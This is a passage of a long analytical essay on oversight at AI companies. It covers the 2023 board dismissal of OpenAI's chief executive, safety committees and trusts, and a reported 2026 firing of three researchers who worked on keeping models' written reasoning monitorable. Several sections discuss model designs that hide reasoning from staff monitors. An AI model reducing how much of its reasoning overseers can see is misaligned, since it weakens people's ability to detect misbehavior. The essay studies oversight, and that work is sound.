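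Sutskever said that he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters. He didn't retract the accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

Eddy also raised doubts about Toner's independence. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei.

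On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call about it. He opposed the merger and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

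These are fair questions about a director judging a chief executive. They don't explain the vote very well, because Sutskever voted for the dismissal and opposed the merger. The argument over the article also counts against Altman's position in one respect, since he was discussing the departure of a director who was supposed to oversee him.

The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted an outside review for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary of the review, and the board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman. Taylor told reporters that the old directors' concerns had not been about product safety, security or finances, and called the episode "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation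 into his ouster* (2024).

That is compatible with the claims about safety approval, because directors can stop trusting a chief executive who misreports a review without thinking that the model itself is dangerous. But OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale assessed either claim.

OpenAI views Musk's lawsuit as an attempt to undermine a competitor, and it won the trial in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the win doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors in 2023.

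### Why the power to dismiss him was not enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman without a vote by investors or employees, and no court overturned their decision. He returned because the directors agreed to it after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

Microsoft made that threat credible. It had no seat on the board, but had the money and computers to employ the whole staff. Altman told employees, in a message OpenAI published, that Microsoft's leaders "were ready to welcome all of us". If the staff had gone, he could have continued much the same work at a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Toner's argument that the mission might survive the company's collapse is much weaker in that situation, because the board would have given up its oversight of the people doing the work.

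The directors had a long memo and knew what Altman had and hadn't told them, but they acted without an independent investigation. WilmerHale found that they acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. Its own review took three months and covered more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. If the directors had hired a firm first, they would have been in a stronger position because they would have known which accusations the evidence supported.

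The directors had a serious reason to hurry. They had four of the board's six votes, the minimum needed to remove Altman, so he could have survived by winning over just one of them. He was also a director and would probably have heard about a long inquiry. Still, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors could have suspended Altman on full pay, secured his messages and announced an outside investigation. Employees might have revolted anyway, but people accept a wait for findings more easily than a dismissal without any.

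The directors' public statement also gave employees nothing they could check, although WilmerHale found that it accurately described their reasons. The directors may have withheld details to protect their sources or to avoid a defamation suit. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, was asking them for a better justification. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly telling employees a simple story about a coup.

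The most damaging gap was the lack of staff support, which the directors hadn't expected. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Besides their loyalty, employees had money at stake, since many were reportedly about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to Heath, though he testified that he hadn't worried about losing them.

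The staff letter is good evidence of what employees wanted, but weak evidence of whether Altman had been honest. A defender of the outcome could say that the staff corrected the board's mistake, since employees who worked with Altman every day were arguably better judges of his leadership than three part-time directors. That is a good argument about his leadership, but it doesn't help much in judging what he told the board, because most employees weren't at its meetings and hadn't seen the memo. The two main accusers also supported his return because they thought the company would collapse without him, but neither withdrew the accusations.

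### What a committee or a trust would change

The comparison has limits. The whole board, which could vote Altman out directly, dismissed him before OpenAI had created the Committee. His accusers were a director and the chief technology officer, and they complained mainly about a pattern of behavior. An engineer who had documented one lie would have less access to directors but a clearer case. OpenAI has also changed its legal structure and raised the number of votes needed for a dismissal. This single case can show that formal power may fail, but not how often.

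The Committee would help most with the problem that Toner ran into in 2022. Its members now review safety test results before major releases, so a chief executive would find it harder to falsely tell them that a panel had approved something. They also couldn't easily miss a launch as big as ChatGPT's. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable role in ordinary releases, though the directors on its safety and risk committee might.

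The Committee and the Trust could each give an investigation more time than the 2023 directors had, because they can look into a complaint without first deciding whether to dismiss anyone. The accused is also not a member of either body, whereas in 2023 Sutskever had to bypass half the board to keep his memo from Altman. But an investigation needs people who can copy messages and interview witnesses, and it is unverified whether either body may hire its own law firm. Without one, members could end up relying, as Sutskever did, on screenshots from a trusted colleague.

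Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule on when the Committee or the Trust would announce its findings about an officer. As a listed company, Anthropic must report its chief executive's departure within four business days, but it doesn't have to say why he was dismissed. OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal the same day in 2023, so speed wasn't the problem. To explain a dismissal publicly, directors would need a written account, with evidence they could lawfully publish, before they voted.

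Neither body can ensure that staff would support it. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, so its researchers may know him better than they knew Toner and McCauley. Sutskever, the chief scientist, interacted infrequently with both women in 2023. Anthropic's trustees are further from the company's daily work than a director would be. Its employees could oppose the trustees by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did, and possibly by voting with the founders to override the Trust.

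Microsoft influenced the outcome in 2023 without having any votes at OpenAI, so investors' lack of votes wouldn't protect the committee or the trust. Amazon and Google hold no voting shares in Anthropic, but they supply it with computing power, and any large AI company could hire its researchers.

The Trust does have an advantage if a dismissal fails. In 2023 the directors who dismissed Altman were themselves the oversight body, so it lost most of its members when three of them left. If staff pressure forced Anthropic's directors to resign, the trustees would still hold the Class T share and could elect replacements, unless shareholders overrode them. At OpenAI, the agreements with the attorneys general would keep the Committee in existence, but its members could still lose their seats on the Foundation board, as Toner and McCauley lost theirs.

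## The October 2026 letter from three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. A week later they published a letter to the Committee and two other bodies at the company. In 2023 Sutskever and Murati had been senior enough to take their accusations straight to directors who could vote Altman out. The three researchers wrote as former employees without that seniority, and they were not trying to remove anyone.

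### How a leak investigation ended in three dismissals

Korbak and Balesni both worked on keeping AI models "monitorable". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can read those steps for signs of misbehavior. A model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable, but staff would see less of what it was doing. All three researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability to monitor their models.

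According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times, the trouble started with that work. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized the two to talk about it.

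Meanwhile, Korbak was dealing with METR over the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete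 messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Its frontier model designs are among its most valuable secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Anthropic, which promised METR employee-like access in October, also told its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

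### Who received the letter

The researchers seem to have emailed the letter before they posted it on 8 October, because it refers to "this email thread". OpenAI had also responded to their recommendations in an internal memo on 7 October. The researchers addressed the letter to three bodies, only one of which consists of directors, though press reports often call it a letter to the board.

The first was the Committee. The second, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. Under the framework OpenAI used to set it up in 2023, the company's leadership appointed its members, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision on a model. The group may be a sensible place to raise a technical worry, but not to accuse the chief executive.

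The third was the Mission Advisory Council, which OpenAI is not known to have described publicly. Its name suggests that it advises on the company's mission, and the researchers counted it among the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. Its members, who chooses them and what powers they have are unverified. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns mentions the other two bodies but not the Council.

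The Safety Advisory Group's members work under OpenAI's management, and because the letter went to all three recipients at once, they received it as soon as the Committee did. This drawback hardly mattered for a letter the researchers were about to publish, but it would matter a great deal to the fictional engineer.

### What the researchers wrote

Korbak and colleagues began with the people still at OpenAI, writing that the company's communications about the dismissals had made them afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the previous week, such as disagreeing openly and asking outside safety organizations for help. If conduct that was acceptable in September was a reason for dismissal in October, nobody could tell what was allowed.

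They then answered the stories about themselves:

- They were not The Information's source and didn't know who was. They had no motive, they argued, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on unmonitorable designs.
- They didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it.
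- Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because she had once needed it for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- They hadn't told the media about their dismissals.

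The letter ends with three recommendations. First, OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Second, it should preserve the monitorability of its models and, while it depends on monitoring for safety, should not pursue developments that reduce monitorability further. Third, it should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and set out clearly how employees may work with those groups.

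The researchers made recommendations for OpenAI as a whole and asked the letter's readers only to share it widely inside the company. They didn't ask the Committee to investigate the dismissals, hear an appeal or give them their jobs back.

### OpenAI's account

When the dismissals became public, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In the following days, it also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI didn't give specifics or link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to Korbak's contact with METR.

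OpenAI's fullest reply was a note from its research leaders on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced. The leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

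OpenAI's internal response to the recommendations went further than its public one. In the internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with them, according to KJZZ. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* found that the public note sided with the researchers on only one point, that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The researchers had asked for more than that. A company can support an industry-wide commitment and still release a less monitorable model while it waits for its rivals to sign. Koch and his co-authors pointed out that OpenAI had released Astra, which by its own assessment is harder to monitor, two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race toward unmonitorable systems.

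OpenAI did more about auditors. The researchers had feared that it might use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but in November it named METR among its embedded evaluators. On the third recommendation, the leaders wrote that they had always encouraged debate, but they didn't say that OpenAI would write down what staff may discuss with outside groups. Wang said "Let's see how that pans out" in response to the company's agreement.

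### What remains in dispute

The three researchers and OpenAI disagree about why it dismissed them, and the reasons the researchers say they heard don't fully match what OpenAI later told reporters.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | He broke clear policies, and the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
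| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company intellectual property | He broke clear policies; Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | IT never removed her access, and she reported the accident | She broke clear policies, but the access itself wasn't the problem |

In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he received the reasons for his dismissal orally, with "nothing put in writing". Hindustan Times reported that all three researchers complained that nobody had told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

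Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has the investigation file but says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normal for an employer, and the file might contain the secrets OpenAI was trying to protect. The researchers have given detailed firsthand accounts, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the deleted messages might have helped either side. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but they also leave an employee with less to show an investigator.

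The claim about a board-level memo is the hardest to assess. The researchers wrote that rumors were circulating inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo", that nobody had raised this with them, and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that such a memo existed or played any part in the dismissals. It is even unclear whether the rumored memo was written for the board or by it. The rumor might have been connected to the email Wang opened or the proposal Balesni discussed with a board member, but there is no public evidence for either.

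If the rumor was true, Committee members who had written or received the memo would be witnesses to part of the case as well as the people the researchers were writing to.

A Committee member could probably resolve much of this by reading the security team's file and speaking to the managers named in it. It is unclear whether the Committee could insist on seeing the file, because its mandate covers safety and security, and OpenAI could argue that this is a personnel matter.

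### A complaint about a decision, not about an executive

The letter differs from the engineer's report in almost every important respect. It disputes a management decision and warns that staff are afraid, but it accuses no named executive of misconduct. The only OpenAI leaders it names are Altman, whose promise about auditors the researchers wanted OpenAI to keep, and Pachocki, with whom they agreed about monitorability. The researchers attached no internal documents, and Korbak probably could not have gone back for any because a security guard had taken his badge when he left.

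The researchers were blunter on social media. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months about the loss of monitorability and believed this was why OpenAI dismissed him. These posts amount to an accusation of retaliation, but they don't identify who made the decision, and whether Altman took part is unverified.

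The researchers also didn't use a protected channel, such as OpenAI's anonymous hotline or a report to the California attorney general. They signed the letter, emailed it after losing their jobs, and then published it. The letter therefore can't show whether the Committee would protect a confidential source, and OpenAI can't have dismissed them for writing it.

The law would probably treat any disclosures the three made outside OpenAI before the letter differently from warnings made inside the company. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI explained in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover disclosures to private third parties or the press. If OpenAI shows that the three gave secrets to an outside safety group, the law probably doesn't protect them, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't. Korbak's warnings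 inside the company could qualify for protection, but he would have to show that they concerned something the law covers and that OpenAI dismissed him because of them.

### Replies from the Committee, lawmakers and regulators

As of December 2026, the Committee, Kolter, Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation were not known to have replied publicly to the letter. The known replies came from OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of the management whose decision the researchers were disputing.

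The Committee's silence doesn't mean that it did nothing. Kolter has said that its proceedings are confidential, and an inquiry into named former employees would be strange to announce. The Committee was also quiet before the letter. Сизов (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reported in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents by 11 September, and that OpenAI hadn't answered a question about his views. The members may have read the letter, asked for the file and agreed with management, or they may never have discussed it.

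When Christiano joined the Committee in September, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about companies, before the dismissals, but it is also a fair standard for a company's oversight committee. The Committee could meet it without discussing anyone's employment if it confirmed that it had received the letter and said whether it had looked into the claim that staff were afraid.

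Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote within days of the dismissals that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

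OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, and whether it did is unverified. A letter from individual members of Congress isn't a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries became public before the letter and concern AI safety and security, not the dismissals. Investigators in either inquiry could still ask what staff had told the Committee. The attorney general has a particular reason to ask, because OpenAI promised him that the Committee would keep its authority.

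### Whether staff see the Committee as a place to turn

The letter shows that three people who knew OpenAI's safety work well thought the Committee was worth writing to. They listed it first among the recipients and knew what it was for. An OpenAI engineer who hadn't thought of the Committee might think of it after reading about them.

The letter is weaker evidence that the researchers expected the Committee to act. They published it soon after sending it and asked for it to circulate among staff, so they were also writing for their former colleagues and the public. Addressing an open letter to an oversight body is a common way to make it formal. Perhaps they would have asked the Committee for more if they had thought it could get them their jobs back, but they may also have decided they didn't want to return.

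The actions of OpenAI's staff while they still worked there are more informative, though few are known to have involved the Committee. Korbak raised his worries about METR's access internally. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member, but whether that person sat on the Committee is unverified. The House Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, described two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. A safety concern that managers turned down because of a deadline is close to the ideal case for the Committee, but it isn't public whether either employee took it there.

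An older case may have discouraged people from writing to directors. In April 2024, the month before the Committee was formed, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. That June, he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had earlier sent board members a memo about weak security, that human resources had formally warned him for doing so, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Whoever was right, employees could conclude that writing to directors is risky, and the October dismissals were similar enough to remind them of that risk.

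The evidence that staff are now afraid is mostly secondhand. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that spirited and critical debates happen every day. Frightened employees are unlikely to speak to reporters, so we would expect few firsthand accounts whether or not the three are right. The Committee could ask OpenAI for better evidence, such as an anonymous staff survey or the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October.

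No comparable letter to Anthropic's trustees has become public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, decided in September that the industry's course was too dangerous, resigned, and issued a public warning. Whether he wrote to the Trust first is unverified. A private letter to either body that led to a quiet correction would leave no public trace, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who had given up on private channels or had already lost their jobs.
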